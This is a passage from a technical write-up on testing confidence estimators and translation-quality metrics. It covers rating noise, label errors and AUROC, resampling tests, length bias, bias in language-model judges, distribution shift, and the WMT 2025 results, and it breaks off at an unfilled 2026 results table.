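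The choice of test data can also widen the range of quality. In 2025, WMT chose difficult source texts and had people rate only the half that the systems had translated most differently. This makes the ratings more informative about differences between systems, but a metric probably correlates better with human ratings on these texts than it would on ordinary ones.

### Errors in the ratings

Suppose a rating is the true quality plus a random error that is unrelated to the true quality and to the estimator's confidence. The error does not change the expected covariance between rating and confidence, but it increases the standard deviation of the ratings, so the correlation shrinks:

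*r*_observed = *r*_true × √*R*.

In this attenuation formula, *R* is the reliability of the ratings, the share of their variance that comes from true quality. If two raters make independent errors of the same typical size, the correlation between their ratings estimates *R*. With a reliability of 0.64, an estimator whose true correlation is 0.70 would have a measured correlation of 0.56, and even a perfect estimator would reach only 0.80.

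The full formula also multiplies by the square root of the confidence score's reliability. Researchers testing an estimator usually have no reason to correct for this factor, because the estimator's users have to deal with the random errors in its scores.

Rating errors lower the correlation more when quality varies little. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, reducing the standard deviation of quality from 20 points to 10 lowers the reliability *R* from 0.80 to 0.50 and the highest possible correlation from 0.89 to 0.71.

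Averaging several ratings of each output helps. If one rating has a reliability of *R*, the average of *m* independent ratings has a reliability of

*mR* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*R*).

A second rating would raise the reliability from 0.50 to 0.67 and the highest possible correlation from 0.71 to 0.82. For most language pairs in the 2025 WMT competition, two people rated each translation, but most of the published results use only the first rating because the second set arrived too late for a complete analysis.

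### Can a metric beat a human rater?

Researchers often score a second human rater as if they were another metric and treat the result as an upper limit for automatic metrics. WMT collected two more rounds of human ratings for the 2023 English–German data. DiIanni and Deutsch compared both rounds with the original ratings and included them with the automatic metrics in a ranking of 34 entries.

| Statistic | Second round | Third round | Best automatic metric |
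|---|---|---|---|
| Tie-calibrated accuracy | 0.586 (5th) | 0.577 (8th) | 0.604 |
| Within-input Pearson | 0.490 (9th) | 0.459 (15th) | 0.543 |
| Pooled Pearson | 0.656 (4th) | 0.722 (1st) | 0.695 |
| Pairwise Difference Pearson | 0.568 (1st) | 0.548 (2nd) | 0.501 |

DiIanni and Deutsch's Pairwise Difference Pearson ranks the human ratings first and second. They count this in its favour because they assume that people judge translations better than metrics do. On Chinese–English, however, it ranks the human ratings only second and fifth, while tie-calibrated accuracy ranks them seventh and eighth.

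A metric can correlate better with a rater than a second rater does, because both raters make random errors, while a metric may predict something close to the average rating. If the correlation between two raters is *R*, a perfect estimator's correlation with either of them is √*R*, which is higher. If the errors are independent, an agreement of 0.568 between two rounds of ratings suggests a ceiling of about 0.75 rather than 0.568. By this estimate, the best metric's correlation of 0.501 would be about 0.66 if the ratings had no random error.

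A metric that beats a second rater may therefore still be far from perfect. The ceiling of √*R* can also be wrong if the raters share a habit, such as overlooking the same kind of mistake, because their agreement then overstates how reliable the ratings are.

### Wrong labels and AUROC

When outputs are simply right or wrong, a rating error flips the label. Ielanskyi and colleagues consider labels that flip at random with probability *p*, whatever the output or its confidence, and derive

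AUROC_noisy = (1 − 2*p*) × AUROC + *p*.

With 10% of the labels flipped, a true AUROC of 0.85 becomes 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.1 = 0.78. This formula holds only if half of the outputs are right and half are wrong.

To derive the general form, let α be the share of outputs labelled right that are really wrong, and β the share of outputs labelled wrong that are really right. Pick one output at random from each labelled group. There are three possibilities:

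1. Both labels are correct, with probability (1 − α)(1 − β). The chance that the output labelled right has the higher confidence is then the true AUROC.
2. Both labels are incorrect, with probability αβ. The chance is then 1 − AUROC.
3. Only one label is incorrect, with probability α(1 − β) + β(1 − α). Both outputs are then really right or both are really wrong, so the chance is 1/2.

Multiplying each chance by its probability and adding the results gives

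AUROC_noisy = (1 − α − β) × AUROC + (α + β)/2,

which Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove for any class balance. With balanced classes and equal flip rates, α and β both equal *p*, and the simpler formula follows.

When errors are rare, β can be much larger than the flip rate. Suppose 950 of 1,000 outputs are right and 50 are wrong, and 10% of the labels in each group flip. Then 95 right outputs get the label "wrong", and only 45 of the truly wrong outputs keep it. Of the 140 outputs labelled wrong, 95 are really right, so β is 0.679. Five of the 860 outputs labelled right are really wrong, so α is 0.006. The AUROC falls from 0.85 to

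0.316 × 0.85 + 0.342 = 0.61.

The same estimator with the same rate of labelling errors would therefore score 0.78 on a primary model that is right half the time and 0.61 on one that is right 95% of the time.

If the flips are unrelated to the confidence scores and α + β is below 1, the true and noisy AUROCs rise together, so with enough data the best estimator stays the best. But the differences between estimators shrink. In the rare-error example, a true difference of 0.05 becomes 0.016, which sampling error can easily hide. Label flips that depend on the confidence score can change the order of the estimators.

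Reversing the formula recovers the true AUROC. *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022) does this for advertisers who want to keep their customers' purchases private. The advertisers flip some labels at random before calculating the totals they send to an advertising platform. The platform knows the flip rate, so it can estimate the true share of each label and then α, β and the AUROC.

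In tests of confidence estimators, the flip rate is usually uncertain, and a small mistake in it can change the corrected AUROC a lot. In the example with 140 outputs labelled wrong, assuming a flip rate of 8% instead of 10% would give a corrected AUROC of 0.74, while assuming 12% would give 1.18, which is impossible. Rechecking the labels of the supposed errors is a safer remedy, especially since there are only 140 of them.

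### Labels from language-model judges

In question answering, a language model acting as a judge often labels answers by comparing them with a reference. Ielanskyi and colleagues collected 14 labels for each answer, using different judge models, prompts and random samples. When they evaluated confidence scores with a single judge, the AUROC varied between judges with a standard deviation of up to 0.04 (a 95% range of about ±0.08). They recommend averaging the AUROC over several judges. Averaging over four roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten helped little further.

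Averaging the judges' AUROCs makes the result more stable but does not remove the bias, because each judge's errors pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Taking a majority vote on each label reduces both the instability and the bias if the judges' errors are independent. With three judges who are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time. In the rare-error example, this would raise the noisy AUROC from 0.61 to 0.73.

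The errors are often not independent, because the reference answer can be wrong. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious problems with most of them. One asked what type of animal the margay and the caracal are, and the reference answer was "(Wild) at", apparently a damaged version of "wild cat". The full text of another was "A Tale of Two Cities?".

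### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the outputs that an estimator will score in use. A bootstrap interval estimates how much a statistic might vary between such samples. The bootstrap draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. It computes the statistic on, say, 1,000 of these sets and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the values. If the statistic uses tie calibration, ε should be chosen again for each set, because choosing it is part of the calculation.

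The items drawn should be independent. Outputs for the same input are not, because a difficult text tends to lower the quality of all its translations. One should therefore draw whole inputs, each with all its outputs.

Suppose 20 systems translate 100 texts, and half of the variance in quality comes from differences between texts. For estimating average quality, the 2,000 translations are worth only

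2,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 190

independent ones. Drawing single translations would make the interval about a third as wide as it should be. The exact factor is different for a correlation, but the mistake is the same.

The same principle applies in other fields. One should draw whole protein chains to test AlphaFold's confidence in single residues, images for street scenes with a label for every pixel, and questions for repeated answers to a question. Drawing only inputs treats the primary models as fixed, so one should also draw systems if the conclusion is meant to apply to new translation systems.

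To find out whether one estimator is better than another, researchers can use a paired permutation test:

1. Convert both estimators' scores to ranks, so that they are on the same scale, and compute the difference in the chosen statistic.
2. For each input, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the two estimators' scores for all the outputs of that input.
3. Compute the difference again, and repeat the swapping 1,000 times.
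4. Count how often the difference is at least as large as the original one, in either direction. If this happens 21 times, the *p*-value is (21 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) = 0.022.

If the estimators were interchangeable, swapping their scores would have no systematic effect. A *p*-value of 0.022 means that a difference at least this large would then occur about 2.2% of the time.

Pairing matters because both estimators are tested on the same difficult inputs and wrong labels. Suppose each correlation has a standard error of 0.03, and the two sampling errors have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is then 0.019, compared with 0.042 if each estimator had its own test set. Two estimators can therefore differ significantly even if their separate bootstrap intervals overlap.

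Large competitions involve many such tests. Lavie and colleagues compared the 2025 metrics using permutation tests with up to 1,000 resamples and a significance threshold of 0.05. The 48 scorers make 1,128 pairs, so about 56 pairs per statistic would differ significantly by chance if all the scorers were equally good. The organisers then went down the list from the highest score and started a new rank whenever a scorer differed significantly from one already in the current rank. They note that this can put two scorers in different ranks even when the test finds no significant difference between them.

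Neither the bootstrap nor the permutation test accounts for the choice of judge if every resample uses the same labels. Suppose the AUROC has a standard error of 0.02 from sampling questions and a standard deviation of 0.04 from the choice of judge. If the two are independent, the combined standard error is √(0.02² + 0.04²), or about 0.045. Testing on more questions could not reduce this below 0.04, while averaging over four judges would reduce it to about 0.028.

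## When the confidence score and the quality measure share a bias

To test an estimator on a language model's answers, researchers need a correctness function, a rule, metric or judge model that labels each answer right or wrong. Random labelling errors make estimators harder to tell apart, but errors that correlate with the confidence scores can make a useless estimator look better than a good one.

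### Why it matters which labels are wrong

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, argue this in four steps:

1. Researchers compute AUROC from the correctness function's labels, because they don't know for certain which answers are right.
2. Suppose the labelling errors are unrelated to confidence, both among the truly right answers and among the truly wrong ones. With enough data, the order of the estimators then stays the same, as long as the labels are better than chance.
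3. Suppose instead that the correctness function tends to accept wrong answers with high confidence or reject right answers with low confidence. The labels then agree with the confidence score for reasons unrelated to the truth, and this raises the estimator's AUROC. The opposite pattern lowers it.
4. The confidence score and the labels usually come from separate calculations, so any such pattern must come from a property of the question or answer that affects both. Length is one example. Rare words may be another, since they can make an answer less probable and also reduce its overlap with the reference.

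Santilli and colleagues' inequalities establish only that the measured AUROC is higher than it would be with equally many random errors. They conclude from the third step that it will also be higher than the true AUROC, but this cannot always hold, because a perfect estimator already has an AUROC of 1. Even so, the bias puts two estimators in the wrong order if it favours the worse one by more than the true difference between them.

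### When short answers win

The overlap metric ROUGE-L can produce such a bias. Its usual version is an F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is a single word and an answer of *L* words contains it, these shares are 1/*L* and 1, so

F1 = 2 / (*L* + 1).

The answer "Hartford" scores 1, but "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" scores 2/7, or about 0.29. At the common threshold of 0.5, the full sentence counts as wrong. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities. A short answer can therefore get both high confidence and a favourable label just because it is short.

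Suppose a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and half of each are right. An estimator gives every short answer a confidence of 0.8 and every long one 0.4. Its true AUROC is 0.5 and its correlation with correctness is 0. Now suppose the correctness function marks 20 of the 50 correct long answers as wrong and makes no other errors.

| Answers | Labelled right | Labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|
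| Short, confidence 0.8 | 50 | 50 |
| Long, confidence 0.4 | 30 | 70 |

With these labels, Spearman's ρ is 0.20 and the AUROC is 0.60. If the 20 errors were divided equally between short and long answers, ρ would still be 0 and the AUROC would still be 0.50.

A second estimator ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.60. Its measured AUROC is 0.58 because 20 of the 120 answers labelled wrong are actually right. The estimator that only measures length now ranks above it.

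### Testing seven correctness functions

Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect in question answering. They compared eight uncertainty methods, including answer probability, semantic entropy and probes on hidden states, on four datasets, using answers from four language models with about 7 billion parameters each. They kept the answers and scores fixed and changed only the correctness function. The seven functions they tried included word-overlap metrics, embedding-based metrics and judge models.

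The ranking of the methods depended on the correctness function. Answer length alone was competitive with the real methods under the word-overlap and text-representation metrics, but ranked last when judge models scored correctness. The prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", while reference answers in such datasets often have only one or two words, so long answers could easily score lower on the overlap metrics.

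To find out which labels to trust, the researchers had four people check each of 450 answers against the reference. Labels from two judge models agreed best with the human labels. One was Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model prompted to compare the answer with the reference. The other was AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. ROUGE-L recall came next. It measures the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Extra words in the answer don't lower recall, but this also means a model can raise its score by listing several possible answers.

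Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend using judge models after checking them against human labels on each new task. Their own check used only answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family as their main judge, so it gives little information about how the judge treats answers from other families.

### Estimators that learn the bias

If a correctness function is biased by answer length, a score such as the answer's probability benefits only if the score happens to depend on length in the same direction. A learned estimator can learn a bias in either direction from its training labels.

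Suppose developers train an estimator on the 200 answers above, using the biased labels. Half of the short answers are labelled "right", compared with 30% of the long ones. An estimator whose only input is length will learn to predict 0.5 for short answers and 0.3 for long ones, although both are equally likely to be right. If the developers test it on new answers labelled the same way, its AUROC will be 0.60, but with accurate test labels it would be 0.50.

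Held-out test data does not reveal this problem, because its labels contain the same kind of error. An estimator with access to hidden states could also learn biases nobody has thought of, such as a judge's preference for a certain writing style. Testing with a different correctness function can help, but only if its errors are different. The safest test uses human labels.

Santilli and colleagues trained one set of probes on labels from the Qwen judge and another on labels from ROUGE-L recall. Probes were among the methods whose relative performance changed most with the correctness function. When the Qwen judge also supplied the test labels, the probes trained on its labels could benefit from its mistakes.

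A learned estimator does not have to rely on length. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes one that uses the question, the answer and a tag for the model that wrote it. Its AUROC was 0.863, compared with about 0.57 for length alone. For 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others incorrectly, the researchers also swapped the answers between models without changing the tags. The AUROC was still 0.705, so the estimator was responding to the answers rather than to the tags. These tests make length an unlikely explanation, but they do not rule out a bias towards some other property of the answers.

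### Picking the correctness function afterwards

If the ranking depends on the correctness function, researchers can make a method look better by choosing a function that suits it. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this could help. For each of 14 scores, they looked for the correctness function and settings that put it in the top three most often. They compared that frequency with how often the score reached the top three when they averaged over several judge models.

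| Score | In the top three, average over judges | In the top three, most favourable function |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| TokenSAR | 0.062 | 0.062 |

Perplexity is based on the average log-probability per token, and TokenSAR is a version that gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. Perplexity's share of top-three places rose from 0.125 to 0.444, although the method had not changed. Researchers could get such a result unintentionally, for example by trying several thresholds and reporting the one that gives the clearest difference.

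Some correctness functions also have technical faults. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used code for ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, returns 0 if either text has fewer than two words, so a perfect one-word answer counts as wrong. The corresponding code for BLEU returns 0 if either text has fewer than four words.

One of their remedies, averaging the AUROC over several judges, also makes it harder to pick a correctness function that gives favorable results. It is cheap because each judge outputs only "yes" or "no", and all the judging in their study cost about $40.

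The other remedy is to use tasks whose outputs can be checked exactly. A program either passes its tests or fails, and software can check whether a text meets constraints such as including a certain word. Judge models did badly on the constrained texts because a valid text can mean something completely different from the reference. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, ranked the confidence scores in roughly the same order as the exact checks did.

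Exact checks avoid the grading problem, but the results may not apply to other tasks. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the best method differed between question answering, constrained writing and programming.

### When length is real evidence

Answer length ranked among the top three of 14 scores in 31% of Ielanskyi and colleagues' tests, even when they averaged over judges, compared with the 21% expected by chance. This suggests that length is informative on some datasets, although it ranked last under Santilli and colleagues' judges.

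Mathematics provides better evidence, because software can compare the final number with the reference, however long the working is. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight models on five benchmarks this way. Scoring responses only by how short they were gave an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Harder problems tend to need longer working and produce more errors, so length is a useful sign of difficulty.

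Other signals may measure little besides length. Althoubi counted expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's solutions to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. The count had an AUROC of 0.807, but only 0.474 after Althoubi removed the linear effect of length, because longer solutions contained more of these words. Length was also less informative on new data. For every model, length's AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500.

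Althoubi recommends reporting the result for length alone alongside any new confidence signal. If an estimator can't beat length, there is no need to run it.

Answer length can be predictive even when no correctness function is involved. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) tests whether uncertainty scores can detect questions that are hard to answer because of a problem with the image. On three models, answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87, compared with 0.67 to 0.77 for semantic entropy.

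### Subtracting the effect of length

If length affects a confidence score but not quality, one can estimate its effect and subtract it. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, fit a straight line that predicts an output's uncertainty *u* from its length *L*:

*û* = α*L* + β.

The corrected uncertainty is *u* − *û*, which measures how much more or less uncertain an output is than usual for its length. Fitting the line that predicts *û* requires no quality labels.

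Suppose the line is *û* = 0.10 + 0.01*L*. An output of 10 tokens has an uncertainty of 0.30, and one of 40 tokens has 0.45. Subtracting the predicted values, 0.20 and 0.50, gives corrected uncertainties of 0.10 and −0.05. The correction reverses the ranking, so the longer output now has the lower uncertainty.

Dividing by length is a simpler correction, but it can overcorrect. In translations by Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty based on whole-output probability rose steeply with length, while two per-token measures, perplexity and average token entropy, fell slightly. Vashurin and colleagues found little relationship between length and quality in most of the translation data, so they subtracted the whole trend in uncertainty with length. On Czech–English, this raised the prediction-rejection ratio for average token entropy from 0.44 to 0.58, with quality measured by COMET.

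For mathematics problems, subtracting the whole trend would discard useful information, because accuracy falls with length. Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit a second line, *q̂*, that predicts quality from length, and use

corrected uncertainty = *u* − *û* − *q̂*.

In the example, suppose accuracy is 0.90 for outputs of 10 tokens and 0.60 for outputs of 40. The corrected uncertainties are then 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80 and −0.05 − 0.60 = −0.65. The longer output is again more uncertain, by the original margin of 0.15. Here accuracy falls with length exactly as fast as uncertainty rises, so none of the original trend was bias.

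The second line requires outputs with known quality. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the full correction improved the prediction-rejection ratio by 0.09 for perplexity and 0.08 for average token entropy, but made no difference for the probability of the whole output. On summaries, the average gains were at most 0.03. The correction rarely helped a measure of disagreement between sampled outputs, which already depended little on length.

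The correction also depends on an unbiased measure of quality. If a word-overlap metric gives long answers low scores, the second line will slope down as if quality really fell with length, and the correction will put the bias back into the confidence score. Even the finding that translation quality is unrelated to length came from automatic metrics. That finding can also depend on the definition of quality, because a longer translation may have more errors in total but no more per word.

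### Comparing answers of similar length

Another approach is to change the test instead of the confidence scores. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose et al., 2026) sorted answers into ten groups by length, computed the AUROC within each group and averaged the results. The table shows averages over three reasoning models and four benchmarks.

| Score | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
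| Length alone | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Feature-Gaps | 0.688 | 0.633 |
| Average token entropy | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.693 |

TokUR reruns the model several times with small changes to its weights. Feature-Gaps is a learned estimator that uses hidden states. U-Lens, the method introduced by Braun and colleagues, combines average token entropy with a measure of how closely a hidden state matches words that express doubt.

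Across all answers, TokUR and Feature-Gaps did better than average token entropy, which needs no training or extra runs. Among answers of similar length, they did worse, so much of their apparent advantage came from length.

Like difficulty, length can still help a user decide which answers to send to a reviewer. The comparison within groups measures what the estimator adds beyond a word count, which requires almost no computation.

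Grouping removes only part of the effect of length, since answers in a group still differ a little in length. The AUROC of length alone within the groups shows how much of the effect remains. *UMAS* (2026) used four groups, which lowered this AUROC from 0.663 to 0.560, still above the chance level of 0.5. The paper also measures how much adding a confidence score improves the AUROC of a regression that already predicts correctness from length.

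Neither method helps much when nearly all the answers have the same length. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), for example, more than 99% of one model's responses stopped at the 256-token limit.

### Can we trust the judges?

Judge models avoid the worst effects of word overlap, but they have other biases. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges rated how verbose other models' responses were. Their ratings correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Length is relevant to verbosity, so this does not establish that judges mislabel long answers as right or wrong. But it does show that judges can share a tendency to rely on length more than people do.

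The risk is greatest when the same model supplies the confidence score and grades the answers. If the model has learned something false, it may give the false answer high confidence and then mark it correct.

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 answers right. It gives high confidence to 640 of the right answers and 100 of the wrong ones, and low confidence to the rest, so the true AUROC of its confidence score is 0.65. The same model then judges the answers. It marks 50 of the 100 high-confidence wrong answers as right and labels everything else correctly, which raises the measured AUROC to 0.74. If the 50 judging errors were split equally between high-confidence and low-confidence wrong answers, the measured AUROC would be 0.64.

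Santilli and colleagues warn about this risk but consider it limited because judges make relatively few mistakes. In the example, however, mislabeling only 5% of the answers still raises the AUROC by 0.09. Wrong answers are scarce, so marking 50 of them correct removes a quarter of the errors that the estimator should have detected.

Recent studies disagree about how much models favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model favoured its own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that some apparent favouritism is just poor judgement. A model that can't answer a question may also fail to recognise a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote the answer. When the analysis allowed for this, only 51% of the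 examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant.

The reason for a judge's error matters less when testing confidence estimators. A model that judges its own answers and accepts its confident mistakes inflates the AUROC, whether it favours its own writing or doesn't know the answer. A correct reference answer should reduce both problems, because the judge then only has to compare two answers. The judges in Santilli and colleagues' study had references, so their low error rate is more plausible than it would be in tasks where the judge has to rely on its own knowledge.

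A judge from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers. It also cites evidence that groups of smaller judges from different companies can reduce bias.

Averaging over judges can't remove a bias they all share. If four judges accept the same 50 wrong answers in the example, each gives an AUROC of 0.74, and so does their average. Their perfect agreement would make the result look reliable.

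Developers can look for this problem by having people check some high-confidence and some low-confidence answers, then comparing how often the judge is wrong in each group. They should do this separately for answers that are actually right and those that are actually wrong, because a judge can have the same overall error rate at both confidence levels and still accept too many confident mistakes. In the example, the judge is 95% accurate overall, but it accepts half of the high-confidence wrong answers and none of the low-confidence ones.

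## When the data or the primary model changes

A confidence estimator learns from one primary model's mistakes on one set of inputs. It can stop working when the inputs are of a new kind, when someone replaces the primary model, or when developers tune the primary model to get high scores from the estimator.

The primary model can fail on new inputs for reasons absent from the estimator's training data. For example, an estimator may have learned that a classifier often fails on blurred photographs. If a new camera tints every picture green and the tint causes errors, the estimator has not been trained on any examples of such errors.

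A new primary model gets different inputs wrong, even if the inputs stay the same. Suppose the old model was wrong on 30% of questions about dates and 10% of questions about names, and the two kinds are equally common. An estimator that learned to give dates confidence scores of 0.7 and names 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.66. If the new model is wrong on 10% of the dates and 30% of the names, the same scores have an AUROC of 0.34, which is worse than chance. The new model also arranges its hidden states differently, which is a further problem for an estimator that uses them.

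Tuning changes the outputs less randomly. Developers may generate several outputs and keep the one with the highest confidence, or use the confidence as a reward in training. Both methods favour good outputs, but they also favour bad outputs that the estimator wrongly scores high.

### When test data overlap with training data

A test detects these problems only if its data differ from the training data in the same way as the data in use. Overlap between the test data and the training data can hide them.

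Suppose 20 systems translate each text, and a developer randomly puts 80% of the translations in the training set. For each translation in the test set, about 15 of the other 19 translations of the same text are in the training set. An estimator could therefore memorise the average rating of each text. If half of the variance in quality comes from differences between texts, predicting that average would give a pooled Pearson correlation of about 0.68. On new texts, the estimator would have no memorised averages to use, and its correlation would be 0.

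The remedy is to keep all translations of a text on the same side of the split. The same goes for scans of one patient and photographs from one fixed camera, which share a background. Near-duplicates are harder to find because they don't match exactly. Examples include two versions of a news story, two wordings of the same question and two proteins with almost the same sequence.

Splitting by text still leaves the same systems in both the training and test sets. If one system tends to write long sentences and get high ratings, an estimator can learn to give long sentences high scores. This can raise even the within-input correlation, but it may not help with a new system that writes differently. What to hold out therefore depends on the change the developer expects.

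| Expected change | What to keep out of the training data |
|---|---|
| New inputs of a familiar kind | All outputs for the test inputs, and near-duplicates of those inputs |
| A new kind of input | A whole hospital, camera, language or subject |
| A new primary model | All outputs of at least one model |
| Tuning against the estimator | Outputs produced after the tuning, with new ratings |

Training and test data can also overlap when developers reuse old competition data. According to Lavie and colleagues, the source-only sentinel in the 2025 WMT competition was trained on earlier WMT data, including the 2024 test set. Its 2025 results are a fair test on new texts, but any results on the 2024 texts could be inflated because its training data included their ratings.

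### New kinds of images

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) introduced FD-Shifts, a benchmark that tests confidence scores for image classifiers on several kinds of unfamiliar images. Researchers had previously tested most methods either on ordinary images or on classes the classifier had never learned, which left out many of the changes a classifier is likely to encounter in use.

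| Change | Images in FD-Shifts |
|---|---|
| New varieties of known classes | Lymph node tissue from other hospitals (CAMELYON-17), wildlife from other cameras (iWildCam), photographs in 13 broad classes (BREEDS), and broad classes of CIFAR-100 with one narrower class left out of training |
| Damaged images | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths |
| New classes of a similar kind | CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier and the reverse, and 40% of the classes in SVHN and iWildCam, left out of training |
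| New classes of a very different kind | Images from an unrelated dataset, such as house numbers for a CIFAR-10 classifier |

In the first two cases, the correct label is still among the classifier's options. For example, a classifier that separates apes from bears can correctly label an ape of an unfamiliar species. In the other two cases, the correct label isn't an option, so every answer is wrong.

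Jaeger and colleagues mainly use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). They prefer it to AUROC because some confidence methods change how the classifier is trained, and therefore which images it gets wrong.

AUROC can improve even when a classifier gets worse. Suppose a classifier makes 50 errors on 1,000 images, and its confidence score has an AUROC of 0.80. Another training method adds 50 errors, all with lower confidence than every correct answer. AUROC rises to about 0.90, the average of 0.80 for the old errors and 1 for the new ones. AURC gets worse, as it should, because the classifier now makes twice as many errors.

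When testing on new classes, the researchers left out misclassified ordinary images so that they would measure only how well a score separates images of unfamiliar classes from correctly classified ones.

One study compared the top softmax probability with methods from fields that had seldom compared their methods with each other's. These included ConfidNet, DeVries and Taylor's confidence output, entropy, several versions of Monte Carlo dropout, and a method that measures how far an image's hidden state lies from those of the training images. The study found that the top probability performed best overall.

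This result casts doubt on the small gains that learned estimators often show on familiar images. A modest change in the data could easily erase an advantage as small as ConfidNet's. But the top probability may still be unreliable on unfamiliar images, since the best of several weak scores can still be weak. Another method may also be better for particular changes in the data, even if it is worse overall.

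Later work on language models partly supports using the simplest score, the answer's probability, as a fallback. In Stacey and colleagues' tests on new datasets, this score beat nearly all the probes on short answers but was no better than chance on long ones.

In Qiu and Miikkulainen's test, RED's variance was usually better than the top probability at detecting random inputs. This result need not contradict FD-Shifts, because the test measured only how well RED detected strange inputs. Jaeger and colleagues object to such tests when the purpose is to find a classifier's errors.

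### New languages and new translation systems

The 2025 WMT competition covered 16 language pairs, many of them new to the competition, and its texts were paragraphs instead of the single sentences of earlier years. Many of the translations came from large language models. COMETKiwi had learned mainly from ratings collected several years earlier.

The table shows average results for the 14 language pairs with reference translations. The first column of numbers is tie-calibrated accuracy for translations of the same text. The second is soft pairwise accuracy, which measures agreement about whole translation systems.

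| Scorer | Needs a reference | Learned from ratings | Single translations | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Yes | No | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | Yes | No | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| COMET22 | Yes | Yes | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| MetricX-25 | Optional | Yes | 0.530 | 0.711 |
| Sentinel, translation only | No | Yes | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | No | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| COMETKiwi | No | Yes | 0.484 | 0.526 |
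| Sentinel, source only | No | Yes | 0.193 | 0.509 |

Soft pairwise accuracy runs a significance test on each pair of systems, once with human scores and once with the scorer's, and gets two *p*-values, *p*_h and *p*_m. Agreement on that pair is

1 − |*p*_h − *p*_m|,

and the final figure is the average over all pairs. If human scores give 0.02 and the scorer gives 0.10, for example, the agreement is 0.92. The source-only sentinel can't tell systems apart and got 0.509, so a value of about 0.5 indicates no useful information.

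By this measure, COMETKiwi barely beat a scorer that is never given the translation. It did slightly worse than the translation-only sentinel in both columns, even though it also received the source text.

YiSi-1 compares the hidden states of words in the translation with those in the reference. Neither YiSi-1 nor chrF learns from human ratings, but both ranked translations of the same text better than the trained metrics did, even though trained metrics had done better in recent years.

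Lavie and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The organisers had deliberately chosen difficult texts, and the texts were longer, so there were fewer per language pair. The competition also covered more varied languages and a wider range of translation quality. Separately, they note that trained scorers do worse in unfamiliar domains and tend to give low scores to translations into languages with little training data.

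The organisers also tested whether the results came from the way they compared systems. They replaced soft pairwise accuracy with a simpler measure that counts only how often the scorer and the raters prefer the same system. The results barely changed, with chrF going from 0.789 to 0.783 and COMET22 from 0.709 to 0.701. The choice of measure therefore didn't explain why the simple metrics did so well, and the organisers call for further analysis.

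In five language pairs, raters put the human reference alone in first place, above every translation system, and in three others they ranked it well below the best systems. In those three pairs, the system-level agreement of chrF was 0.152 lower than in the first five, while that of mr7_2_1, a reference-free scorer, was 0.160 higher. Simple metrics such as chrF therefore depend heavily on good references, which a confidence estimator doesn't have when it is in use.

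We can't tell from the competition how much of COMETKiwi's weakness came from new languages, longer texts or new translation systems. Separating these causes would require more ratings, such as those of old systems on the new texts and new systems on the old ones.

A change of language can also shift an estimator's scores without changing their order. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on artificial translations of controlled quality and found evidence that the metrics score equally good translations differently in different languages. If a metric scores Estonian translations 0.1 lower than equally good German ones, a threshold of 0.8 would reject some Estonian translations but accept German ones of the same quality. The within-input correlation wouldn't reveal this, because it only compares translations within one language. *XQ-MEval* proposes putting the scores for all languages on a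 common scale.

### The 2026 results

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2026) report the next year's results in *Findings of the WMT26 Shared Task on Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Systems*, and *Hy-MT3* reproduces some of them. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, a general-purpose language model that rated translations without references, did much better than COMETKiwi.

| Scorer | Single translations, 2025 (accuracy) | Single translations, 2026 (PDP) | Whole systems, 2025 | Whole systems, 2026 |
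|---|---|---|---|---|
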